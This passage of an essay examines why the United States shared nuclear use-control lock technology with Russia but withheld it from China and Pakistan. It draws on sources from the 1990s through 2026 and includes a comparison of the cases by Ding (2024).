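Presidents Biden and Putin started a new dialogue on nuclear stability in 2021, but the United States suspended it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, *Everything Counts*, 2022). New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents has no end date, so its notification duties still apply.

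As of 2026, no exchange on warhead security between the American and Russian weapons laboratories is publicly known to be active. David Nokes and Paul White, two of the Americans who started the exchanges, have said they regret that younger scientists no longer meet their Russian counterparts. Restarting the work would be legally difficult. According to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *VNIIA FGUP*, VNIIA is under American sanctions and one of its subsidiaries makes control systems for Russian cruise missiles.

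## China's request for locks and the American refusal, 1990 to today

While American laboratories were helping Russia guard its warheads, China's weapons scientists were asking the United States for locks. From 1990 they usually asked through Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at Los Alamos and made nine trips to China in ten years. "Every trip, they asked for that," Stillman told the Washington Post (Coll 2001, *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs*). The United States never supplied the locks. Instead, the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for a few years on guarding nuclear material, but stopped in 1999.

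### Why Chinese scientists wanted locks

When Chinese leaders ordered the army to clear the protesters from Beijing in 1989, the general commanding the 38th Army refused to lead his troops in. The scientists told Stillman that splits in the military during the Tiananmen crisis had shown the danger of someone using nuclear weapons without authority. In 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, the military commander in Xinjiang had reportedly threatened to seize the weapons at the Lop Nor test site while he was fighting off Maoist radicals.

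China had asked for help with locks before Tiananmen. Harold Agnew, who had promoted the first American locks in 1961, visited Lop Nor as a private citizen after leaving Los Alamos. Hecker dates the visit to 1982. Agnew's hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials turned it down, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The officials' reading of the treaty was also doubtful, because China met its definition of a nuclear-weapon state. The Atomic Energy Act was a better reason to refuse, since it then barred sharing secret weapons data with countries that were not allies.

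Tiananmen therefore probably made an existing wish more urgent. China seems to have wanted the technology to control its own weapons, although a suspicious American might have concluded that it had always wanted to see American warhead electronics and had found a more sympathetic reason to ask. The Chinese asked Stillman for older PAL technology, which they said would not endanger American weapons, whereas a spy would have had more use for the latest kind. Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official under President Clinton, also believed their interest in control was genuine.

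Chinese officials wanted information so that they could build the locks themselves. They reportedly distrusted American devices, much as Russian officers later distrusted American monitoring equipment.

### Guests who reported to Washington

In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nor at the invitation of Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to the weapons program. Three of the five worked in intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that their Chinese hosts knew this.

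Stillman called his method "ASKINT", for "just ask them". He came home with photographs, a history of the program and the names of more than 2,000 scientists. According to Pan's history of nuclear diplomacy between the two countries, what the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. Stillman said in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (2001), that after each trip he voluntarily told a US agency what he had seen, usually by handing over his typed notes. The agency gave him no assignments but reimbursed his airfare for three of the trips. Chinese security officials might have seen little difference between this and spying.

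China let Stillman in anyway. He thought the scientists wanted to brag about what they had built and wanted Americans to hear about it. That makes sense for a country with a small arsenal, since a deterrent works only if the other side believes in it. The visits also benefited the United States, which learned a great deal about Chinese weapons without having to give China a lock.

### Refusal or indecision

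Campbell recalled "a big debate" in Washington over how far to go in helping China with locks. Coll reports that American officials ultimately declined. Altair, a Polish aviation magazine, gives a slightly different account in its summary of a November 2007 New York Times report. It says the Clinton administration considered sharing PAL secrets with China, worried that the Chinese would learn enough about warhead design to improve their own warheads considerably, and shelved the idea. Other accounts mention fears that China would learn to defeat American locks and that Washington would seem to be selling secrets to Beijing. Some of them say the administration never made up its mind.

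The worry that China could learn to defeat American locks is weak for the older types it asked about, and Chinese engineers would also have needed to get hold of an American weapon first. The worry about warhead design is more serious, because advice on where to put a lock is hard to separate from advice on the warhead's arming circuits.

The political fear was realistic. By 1998 a House committee was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and Republicans were blaming Clinton's policy of engagement. If his administration had helped China with its nuclear weapons, it would have struggled to explain how that made Americans safer.

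The accounts that Washington refused and the accounts that it failed to decide may describe the same events. In 1994 Yang advised Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, that he could visit as a scientist and deal directly with the weapons laboratory, or as an official and deal with the military commission above it, but that there should be "no mixing". The requests that Stillman carried came from scientists, so Washington could let them lapse without a formal answer, and no public document records a presidential decision about them. Washington did make a decision about the wider laboratory exchange, which left very little room for cooperation on locks.

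### What the laboratories were allowed to discuss

In February 1994 Yang brought a Chinese delegation to the three American weapons laboratories. It included General Qian Shaojun, from the military commission, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Because Americans had seen Lop Nor, the visitors asked to see the Nevada test site, but the Energy Department refused.

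Hecker went to China that March. He and his colleagues then wrote in a paper for the Energy Department that Chinese weapons were built mainly for reliability, with safety left to procedures. The warheads apparently were not one-point safe. A one-point-safe weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its high explosive goes off by accident at any single point. In October he led a group to the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. China carried out a nuclear test that week, but Hecker did not know about it at the time.

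After the trip, Hecker recommended starting with general science, the conversion of defense work to civilian use, nonproliferation, and weapons safety, in which his hosts had shown particular interest. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and to safeguards, the measures that keep track of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. If they would not approve talks on weapons safety, they were very unlikely to approve sharing locks. This is the best evidence that the United States refused China's request, in effect if not in a formal reply.

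Joint workshops began in 1996, and the program held five large ones in its first two years. They covered export controls, checking compliance with treaties, and the protection and accounting of nuclear material. The Americans reportedly also explained how they checked the reliability of people who handle nuclear material. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week demonstrating a complete protection system at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing. Barriers and alarms in such a system keep outsiders away from the plutonium or uranium. Instruments measure how much is there, and staff compare the result with the records, so they will eventually catch an employee who removes a little at a time.

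China needed this, because on his first visit Hecker had found nuclear security at the same institute lax or nonexistent. But better accounting for plutonium does not stop an officer who already has a finished warhead, the danger the Chinese had described to Stillman. Both governments also brought civilian laboratories into the exchange, and Los Alamos lost much of its contact with the Chinese weapons scientists who had asked for locks.

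### The Cox report

The House committee under Representative Christopher Cox first investigated the satellite companies, then added the nuclear laboratories in October 1998. Three years earlier, an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about American warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), the committee announced on 25 May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on the W88, the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile, and on six other warheads. *The China Problem*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the committee also said Chinese spies had focused for decades on the relatively open national laboratories and had almost certainly not stopped.

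The informant's evidence could not have come from the joint workshops, which started a year after he turned up. The earlier visits are harder to rule out as a source. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that such exchanges inevitably revealed something, especially with the American program so far ahead.

The Chinese government tried to discredit the report. On 31 May it had a man download technical details of American warheads from the internet in front of television cameras (Laris 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). This showed that much about American warheads was public, but not that China had got its W88 information that way. That summer, in an angry speech over dinner with Stillman, Hu Side said of China's smaller warheads, "We did not need you." Chinese physicists had told Stillman that they began the research in the 1970s and finished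 it once they had powerful enough computers. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Cox replied that Chinese scientists mixed accurate information with disinformation.

Independent specialists at Stanford criticized the report in December 1999, though they did not clear China. They wrote that some of its important facts were wrong, that a number of its conclusions were unwarranted, and that readers could not tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from open sources. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence in April 1999, agreed that espionage had given China basic design information on the W88 and had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It saw no sign yet that the stolen information had changed China's deployed missiles.

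The Jeremiah panel also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts and mentioned their possible value for safety and for command and control. Hecker sums this up as advice not to abandon scientific contacts. His summary is a little stronger than the recommendation he describes, but the panel clearly did not think that proof of spying settled whether the contacts should continue.

Nobody made the assessment before the contacts ended. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged the contacts, and the Chinese government then ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. Relations were already very bad because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May. China's later requests suggest that the Cox report mattered more than the bombing.

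### Two conditions and a long detour

At the end of 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to General Qian that the United States was willing to resume cooperation. Qian wanted a second letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks could get officials in Washington to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial, and he gave up after several attempts in 2005 and 2006.

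Hu told Hecker that Qian would not give way because many people in China had believed the Cox report. The scientists who built the country's bombs found that even friends and relatives now thought they had copied others' work. The United States could easily have put a sentence in a letter, but the officials who accepted the report would have considered it false.

Cooperation with Chinese civilian institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped improve protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing. Hecker believes this cooperation greatly improved security at every Chinese nuclear site, including the military ones. But elsewhere in the same account he says he is not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, since the Americans had lost direct contact with it, and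 this more cautious statement fits the evidence better.

Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and resumed talks with the Chinese weapons scientists as an academic. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the main program, which held six workshops in Beijing between 2014 and 2019. Most were on nuclear terrorism, and the last two were on North Korea. In one exercise, young specialists from both countries invented ways for terrorists to get radioactive material and spread it in a fictitious city. In the next exercise, they tested which arrangements of radiation detectors would catch the attackers.

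The organizers deliberately stayed away from equipment details. They reasoned that China could by then build any security system it wanted, so the useful questions were what to protect against and how the two countries might respond together. This also avoided American worries about losing technology. The program does not seem to have dealt with control of China's own warheads. It stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic. Brandt and Hecker admit that its success is hard to measure, but they point to good attendance and Chinese requests to continue.

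Official relations worsened in the meantime. Pan dates the break in civilian nuclear cooperation to 2018, when the United States heavily restricted nuclear exports to China. On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from both countries met for an unofficial dialogue at the training center near Beijing. NTI, the Washington nonprofit that organized the meeting with two Chinese bodies, says strategic competition has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security" (NTI 2026). The participants discussed new reactor types, attacks on civilian nuclear plants, and using AI to detect intruders, but the published agenda does not mention warheads.

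In an account dated the second day of that meeting, Hecker still thinks the cooperation of the 1990s was right. He says that China's laboratories became world-class without American help and that the United States mainly lost its ability to see what they were doing. This is a strong argument against the Cox committee's view that China's program depended on theft. It also implies that China needed American help less than supporters of that help thought, which may be true of locks as well.

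### Whether Chinese weapons have locks

Nobody outside China has shown publicly whether its warheads have PALs. The usual claim is that China got them from Russia. Coll writes that by the mid-1990s China had turned to Russia for PAL technology, and the Los Alamos paper of May 1994 said Russia might already have helped. The two reports may not be independent, since Stillman worked at Los Alamos until a few months before his former colleagues wrote the paper.

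Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, and the head of the Chinese academy visited Russia in July 1993, so Russia had the opportunity to help China with locks. But Hecker reviewed the Russian literature on this cooperation and found that the work dealt mainly with weapons science, not with safety or security. Russian help with locks is therefore plausible but unproven. China could also have built a simple lock on its own. It had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and a lock like the first American ones is much easier to make.

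In the 1990s China relied heavily on storing its warheads apart from its missiles. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat* that the country had about 18 intercontinental missiles, kept without fuel or warheads, which took 24 hours to prepare. A colonel could not fire such a missile on impulse, so the American refusal probably did less harm than Stillman feared. A lock would still have helped if a rebellious unit had captured a depot and had a day to prepare a missile, and after Tiananmen the scientists had some reason to worry about that.

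Storing warheads apart from missiles is becoming less useful as China's forces change. The arsenal has grown to perhaps 600 warheads, and Hecker describes a shift toward larger and more varied missile forces kept at higher readiness. A missile submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads. If Chinese weapons lack good locks, the risk is greater now than when the scientists first asked. American and Chinese officials no longer have a working channel for discussing it.

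## Pakistan: locks withheld, other help given, 1998 to today

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India tested several of its own. In October 1999 the Pakistani army overthrew the elected government. In Feaver's framework, a hostile neighbor and a history of coups pull a new nuclear state's controls in opposite directions, and Pakistan now had both. According to the New York Times, American officials debated whether to share security techniques with Pakistan right after the tests, and debated it again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Bush administration decided not to give Pakistan locks, but it paid for fences, detectors and training.

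### From the coup to the American offer

General Pervez Musharraf, who led the coup, put the weapons under a single organization. In 2000 his government set up the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and commanders that decides on nuclear use. Its staff, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), runs almost everything from storage to war plans and has its own guards. General Khalid Kidwai led the SPD for more than a decade, and much of what outsiders know about Pakistani use control comes from him.

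Pakistan had asked for American help with physical security even before September 2001, according to a former Energy Department official cited by the Institute for Science and International Security. Grotto and Hammer report in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* that a "Liaison Committee" of scientists from both countries met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure codes for its arsenal. That date is doubtful, because NBC's 2004 report on the committee, summarized that year in Dawn's *US helping protect N-assets*, described work done since the September 11 attacks.

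The September 11 attacks made the matter urgent. A few weeks earlier, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed how to build a bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*. As the United States prepared to attack the Taliban, Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six secret locations because his government was not sure that American forces would spare it if he refused to cooperate. The United States would soon offer to help Pakistan guard these weapons.

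According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security* (2001), Bush administration officials first denied holding any talks on nuclear security. By mid-November, Secretary of State Colin Powell had confirmed that he had discussed the subject with Musharraf. Powell also offered to show Pakistani officials how the United States protected its own weapons. When reporters asked whether Pakistan had accepted, its foreign minister, Abdul Sattar, reportedly answered, "Who would refuse?" Officials in Washington were secretly debating locks, which Powell did not mention in his public offer.

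### The lawyers' ruling

The New York Times described a dispute between atomic scientists, who wanted to share the technology, and officials at the State Department and elsewhere, who ruled that sharing it would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. The government does not seem to have published the ruling, so outsiders have had to infer the reasoning from what people who followed the debate have said.

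Pakistan is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so the American promise not to help such countries acquire nuclear weapons applied to it. The officials evidently read that promise broadly. According to *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007), in practice the United States could often share equipment that also had ordinary uses, such as fencing or radiation detectors, but not equipment that was useful only in a nuclear weapon, even if the purpose was safety.

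This rule is easy to apply, which probably appealed to officials, but it doesn't account for how the equipment affects the risk. Under it, the United States could supply a helicopter that might carry warheads to a launch site, but not a switch that stops a warhead from arming.

George Bunn, who had helped draft the treaty as a government lawyer, told CJR that the text was unclear about whether Americans could even discuss with Pakistan how PALs work. He was fairly confident that other rules forbade it, and said that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, "would never approve." But that group's guidelines are voluntary, so defying them would have damaged American credibility without breaking a treaty.

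The Atomic Energy Act was a firmer obstacle to sharing secret details, though President George W. Bush might have been able to share them by arguing that a lock qualified under the 1994 paragraph on controlling nuclear weapons. But he would have had to send Congress an agreement, and the administration was hiding its other nuclear aid to Pakistan in secret parts of the budget.

In 2002, Congress made it American policy to work with India and Pakistan on "modern, effective systems" to protect nuclear weapons from theft and unauthorized use, with a target date of September 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, the law also required the help to comply with the treaty, and its drafters denied that it recognized either country as a nuclear-weapon state. The law supported the purpose of use-control locks but did not settle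 whether sharing them was legal.

Steve Coll, who had reported on the debate for The New Yorker, told CJR that some officials were also worried that pressing Iran to obey the treaty would be harder if the United States seemed to be bending it for Pakistan. This was a reasonable concern, but the administration was less careful with India. In 2005 it agreed to seek civilian nuclear trade with India, which had also built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and it later obtained an exemption for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

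In *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis observes that determined administrations had evaded such legal restrictions before, and cites Nixon's help to France. That help is a good precedent for getting around the Atomic Energy Act but not the treaty, which did not forbid it.

### Secrecy, terrorism and Agnew's answer

Some officials also feared that sharing PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Robert Windrem, an NBC producer who had co-written a book on proliferation, said any country able to build a nuclear weapon could easily make PALs. If so, Pakistan did not need American help with a basic lock. It was more likely to lack the protection against tampering, the part American officials most wanted to keep secret.

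They also had reason to doubt that Pakistan would keep an American secret. In early 2004 the world learned that A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After that, it would have been much harder to argue for giving Pakistan a tamper-resistant lock.

The scientists who favored sharing considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. But in 2001 the Defense Department thought Pakistan probably stored its weapons in component form, and a lock on the arming circuit does nothing to stop a thief who takes a loose core of uranium or plutonium. A PAL protects an assembled weapon, which Pakistan was most likely to have during a crisis with India. The scientists' concern about Pakistani officers in wartime was therefore a stronger argument for sharing than their concern about terrorists in peacetime.

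Harold Agnew, who had promoted the first American locks, told the New York Times in 2007 that it was nonsense for lawyers to call the technology classified, and that anybody who joined the nuclear club should get help with it. He cared most about preventing unauthorized use, whoever owned the weapon. He knew better than almost anyone how little the first locks revealed, so his opinion on secrecy deserves weight. But he did not answer the lawyers' other point, that the treaty exists to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

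### Why Pakistan was cautious

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, because some American PALs accept codes that disable the weapon, and a lock designed to resist tampering is very hard for its new owner to inspect. Washington would still have needed a way to signal the lock or make it fail at a preset time, but Pakistani engineers might never have been able to rule that out. The officials also remembered that after the aid cutoff of 1990, the United States had withheld fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for.

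Pakistan could have avoided a kill switch by accepting only ideas and building the lock itself. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who had been in charge of arms control at the SPD, said this also failed because the Americans wanted to know the broad design of the Pakistani weapon, while the Pakistanis wanted only the concept of the lock. The Americans may have had an innocent reason to ask, since they could not give detailed advice about a lock without knowing how the warhead armed, but an intelligence officer would have wanted the same information.

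Lewis thinks Pakistan may have worried less about a kill switch than about revealing ordinary military secrets. French experts had apparently disclosed a lot about their designs in return for negative guidance, and Pakistan's leaders were presumably unwilling to do the same.

They were also protective of the weapons' locations. The best defense against thieves is often to gather the weapons at a few heavily guarded sites, but this makes them easier for an enemy to destroy. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2005 that the danger of a surprise attack had hardly affected Russia's storage decisions but was a prominent concern in India and Pakistan.

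Pakistan feared the United States as well as India. At a Senate hearing in January 2005, John Kerry asked Condoleezza Rice what would happen to Pakistan's weapons after a radical Islamist coup. She replied that the administration was "prepared to try to deal with it," according to the Congressional Research Service. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said in 2010 that the United States had no intention of taking over any of the weapons. The next year, American commandos killed bin Laden deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistanis began to debate publicly whether the United States or India could reach the weapons.

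These fears could have made American help counterproductive. Lewis warned that if Pakistani officials thought American advisers had learned where the weapons were, the officials might assemble and move them early in a crisis, or even keep a few assembled weapons hidden all the time.

Musharraf also had to consider violent anti-American opposition at home. The academic Rizvi told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that his country needed American technology, guidance and training, but would not give American scientists access to its weapons program. The United States largely accepted those limits.

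### What the $100 million bought

The Energy and State Departments designed the aid program, drawing on their experience in Russia. The New York Times reported that it had cost almost $100 million over six years. Lewis estimated that this was roughly 1% of American aid to Pakistan in the period. Pakistan imposed three conditions: it would choose the technology, the SPD would receive it, and the Americans would not intrude where they were not wanted.

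| Kind of help | What public accounts describe | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of sites | Fences, intrusion detectors, surveillance and identification systems | Which sites the SPD sent them to |
| Detection and accounting | Monitors that scan people and vehicles for radioactive material, and instruments for keeping track of it | How Pakistani staff used them |
| Helicopters and night-vision goggles | Equipment for security forces | Whether it was all for nuclear sites |
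| Training | Sandia trained about 200 Pakistanis, who went home to train others | How much their practice changed |
| Training center | American money for construction in Pakistan | How much of the center the money paid for |

The helicopters and goggles are the most doubtful items because the United States also openly gave such equipment to Pakistan's security forces. Lewis could not tell whether the $100 million included that equipment. The training center was still far from operational in 2007, according to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*, and had not opened by late 2010.

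The training probably did the most to prevent unauthorized use. American experts helped Pakistan develop a system for checking the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. Pakistan adapted it, and its version appears to focus more on personal finances and religious attitudes, and less on drinking, than the one Americans had supported in Russia. Like locks, these checks guard against misuse by insiders, but they don't require a foreign part in the warhead.

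Pakistan did not let the Americans visit the sites or meet the people who worked there. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Energy Department, said in 2009 that there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent the money, but still called it "money well spent." He may have had secret evidence. The main public evidence of success is that nobody is known to have stolen a Pakistani weapon or used one without authority, which was also true before the program began.

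### A story held for three years

The New York Times learned about the program in 2004 but agreed to wait after the White House argued that publicity could harm it. The newspaper raised the matter again in early November 2007, after Musharraf had declared a state of emergency, and the White House dropped its objection. A spokesman said so many details had already come out that there was no point in maintaining the objection, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NY Times Says It Held Back Story on Pakistan-US Nuclear Security Program*. The Times published its article on 18 November.

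CJR complained that the delay had deprived readers of a debate about whether the aid was legal. The complaint is fair, because the newspaper could have discussed what the treaty allowed without revealing where Pakistan had put the equipment, and NBC and The New Yorker had already published much of the story.

Pakistan's Foreign Office called the article distorted and exaggerated, and said Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear (Dawn, *N-weapons security report distorted*, 2007).

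The American reports also conflicted about the locks. Earlier that November, Windrem had written that in 2003 the United States secretly gave Pakistani scientists technology and training to develop PALs. He said American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of how PALs work. The New York Times reported that the administration had decided not to share the system. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, took the Times report as the definitive answer. But the newspaper also quoted officials who said the United States had shared ideas about such safeguards, though not the technology. It did not make clear which countries they meant.

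Most likely, the United States supplied no locks or secret designs, but American scientists explained some of the principles. If so, Pakistan learned about as much as McNaughton had told the Soviet Union in 1962. This might have disappointed the American scientists who wanted to share PALs, but it is close to what Feroz Khan said the Pakistanis had asked for.

### How good Pakistan's own locks are

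Pakistani officials say Pakistan built its own coded locks without American help. Since the early 2000s, Kidwai has described them as the "functional equivalent" of PALs. He argued that a country able to make nuclear weapons and missiles could surely make a lock. Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist who helped lead the weapons program, said Pakistan installs the locks when it makes the weapons. Current and former officials say at least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate the launch codes.

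Kidwai's argument is convincing for a simple lock. Pakistan had strong reasons to want locks and had read about the American ones, so it would be surprising if it had built none. But nearly everyone who vouches for the locks has worked for the Pakistani government, which wants its arsenal to look safe, and no independent expert is known to have examined one.

Lewis doubts that Pakistan's devices are PALs in the modern American sense. Based on the public descriptions, he thinks a pilot or missile crew arms the weapon by entering a code in the cockpit or at the launcher, and that someone might be able to bypass the device. He may be right, but Mubarakmand's remark could also describe a lock built deep inside the warhead. The evidence that Pakistan has some kind of coded control is stronger than the evidence that the control would defeat a skilled person with enough time.

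In peacetime Pakistan relies more on separation. Mubarakmand said in 2013 that it keeps each weapon in three or four parts at three or four locations, and assembles it only at the last moment. This makes it very hard for one officer to use a weapon, although it also gives a thief more places to look for a core. But Kidwai has said the weapons would be "ready to go in no time," so the separation may not last long in a crisis. Commanders might then receive the codes early, in case they lost contact with headquarters, and the lock would no longer restrain them.

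### India

American officials also talked to India about nuclear safety. The US Department of State's *U.S. Confident in Pakistan's Protection of its Nuclear Arsenal* (2001) described it as part of the American dialogue with both India and Pakistan, and the 2002 law covered both countries. But there is no good public evidence that the United States offered India locks or that India asked for them.

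India had less reason than Pakistan to ask for help. Its army has never taken power, and for many years civilian agencies kept the warheads' parts separate from the forces that would deliver them. India was also very secretive about its weapons, and accepting help could have looked like an admission that they were unsafe. Washington worried less about India than about Pakistan, which had militants and a history of coups.

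The treaty treats India and Pakistan alike, so it does not explain the difference in American attention to them. India now has missile submarines and cannot keep their warheads in a depot, so it may need good locks or strict procedures more than it did in 2001.

### Short-range weapons and the fighting of May 2025

Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a mobile missile with a range of about 60 kilometers, in April 2011. Kidwai has said that Pakistan built such weapons to deter a quick conventional invasion by India. The Nasr has to be close to the fighting to hit advancing troops, and its warhead has to be assembled before those troops overrun it. Its crew might be under attack and out of contact with headquarters. These conditions give Pakistan a reason to release the weapons and codes early. Kidwai insists that the central authorities keep control, but no war has tested these arrangements.

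*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that American officials became much less confident about Pakistan's nuclear security, partly because of these weapons. In October 2022 President Biden called Pakistan "one of the most dangerous nations in the world" and said its nuclear control lacked "cohesion". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency was less critical in its 2025 assessment, quoted by the Deccan Herald, which said that Pakistan was maintaining the security of its nuclear materials and its nuclear command and control.

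In May 2025, after militants killed tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan fought for several days. India struck Pakistani air bases, and repair contracts later showed damage at Sargodha, near underground sites that may store weapons or missiles. Local videos suggested at least one explosion in the nearby Kirana Hills, but India denied targeting them. On 10 May Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defense minister later said the meeting never happened.

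No public evidence has emerged that Pakistan assembled warheads or lost control of any. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, a Pakistani view of the crisis, argues that nuclear deterrence succeeded in preventing a general war, although it did not prevent limited attacks. That is plausible, but limited attacks are a problem for use control. If Indian missiles can hit bases near suspected nuclear sites, Pakistani commanders have more reason to move weapons out of their bunkers early in the next crisis, and weapons are harder to guard on the road.

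Pakistan also changed its chain of command in November 2025, when a constitutional amendment created a commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from the army on the army chief's recommendation. *Pakistan's nuclear posturing continues to raise serious security concerns* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, relayed criticism of the military's dominance over nuclear command. Indian outlets have an interest in making Pakistan look dangerous. Tighter army control could even make it harder for a junior officer to act alone, but it does not protect Pakistan from a coup by the army's own leaders.

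### What remains of American help

Pakistan had about 170 warheads in January 2026 and India about 190, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in The EurAsian Times (2026). US intelligence agencies warned in their 2026 threat assessment that tensions between the two countries "remain a risk for nuclear conflict" (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2026).

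It is unclear when the American aid program ended, or whether all of it did. Grotto and Hammer found that officials had discussed a second phase in November 2007, but that some people believed the program had finished that year. Pakistan denied 2009 reports of new talks. No American program to secure Pakistani warheads is publicly known to be active in 2026.

Pakistan now works openly with the International Atomic Energy Agency instead. In November 2026 it hosted the agency's network of nuclear security training centers, with participants from 49 countries, and exhibited Pakistani-made security equipment (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan reaffirms nuclear security* (2026)). The opening session was at Pakistan's own nuclear security center. American money may have helped build it, but public accounts of the aid do not name the center they describe.

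Americans and Pakistanis still discuss unauthorized use. In May 2026, experts and officials from both countries held their second annual workshop on "fail-safe reviews," in which a government examines its own protections against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The United States has conducted two such reviews. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), the participants recommended that reviewers hold no operational job in the nuclear force and that people who report a weakness not be punished.

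Any Pakistani review would stay secret, and no foreigners would take part. Pakistan would not have to reveal a warhead design or install an American device, so this kind of help avoids most of both governments' objections to sharing locks. But Americans would have no way to know whether Pakistan had fixed anything. The organizers plan to meet again in 2027.

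## Why some transfers happened and others did not: a 2024 comparison

By 2003 the United States had described coded locks to the Soviet Union, worked with Russia on guarding warheads, and withheld locks from China and Pakistan. The main attempt to explain these differences is *Keep your enemies safer* by Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues that other scholars have focused on whether Washington had good reasons to help and neglected whether the help was feasible.

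In Ding's account, whether a transfer is feasible depends on how complex the technology is. When it is simple, conveying the basic idea is enough, and an official can do that in a speech. When it is complex, scientists also have to pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by working together and can't fully write down. Ding thinks they need trust built through close technical cooperation to do this without exposing secrets or weaknesses in their own weapons.

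### Know-how that is not in the manual

At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, a Russian engineer remarked that nuclear weapons stink when someone takes them apart. The Russians and Americans in the room nodded because they knew the smell, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. Over the years, the materials in a warhead react with each other and give off gases. An engineer who has opened many warheads may sense that something is wrong with one, but would struggle to explain in a manual how to do it.

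In December 1995, an American official asked Lev Ryabev, the Russian deputy minister, what worried him most about maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. "People," he answered, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable. He expected the weapons to change in small ways over time, and feared that people who had never designed or tested one would misjudge the risk.

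Engineers usually share knowledge of use controls through questions and answers, and each answer reveals a little about the weapon. They will give vague answers to someone they distrust, but with someone they trust, they can decline one question without ending the conversation.

The security officials who monitor the scientists also need reassurance. Rodion Voznyuk, of the Snezhinsk laboratory, said that the early workshops showed Russian security staff that scientists could talk to Americans without breaking the rules. Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian weapons engineer, lectured at Sandia after his minister told him to explain broad approaches and leave out the details.

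### The four cases

Ding compares four cases, using archives and interviews with people in a position to know. They fall into a table with complexity on one side and earlier cooperation on the other:

| | Little cooperation between the scientists | Close cooperation between the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: shared | No case |
| **Complex technology** | China, 1990–1999, and Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

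The empty cell matters little, since sharing a simple idea with trusted colleagues should be the easiest combination of all.

The first locks were simple, and Evgeny Avrorin recalled that Soviet and American weapons laboratories had no direct contact before they began cooperating.

In the Russian case, scientists from both countries had already measured two nuclear explosions together and begun a series of symposia when their governments started negotiating the warhead agreement in February 1994. The negotiations took only three short rounds, which Paul White of Los Alamos credited to the trust the scientists had built. Olga Vorontsova said the early projects had reassured her side that secrets would not leak and that neither country was far ahead. The two sides later completed more than 100 joint projects.

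The best evidence that distrust blocked a transfer comes from Pakistan. According to Feroz Khan, the talks on locks failed over American questions about the weapon's design. The evidence for China is less direct because Washington restricted the laboratory exchange before the scientists could find out how much they were willing to tell each other about warheads.

### Other explanations for the same record

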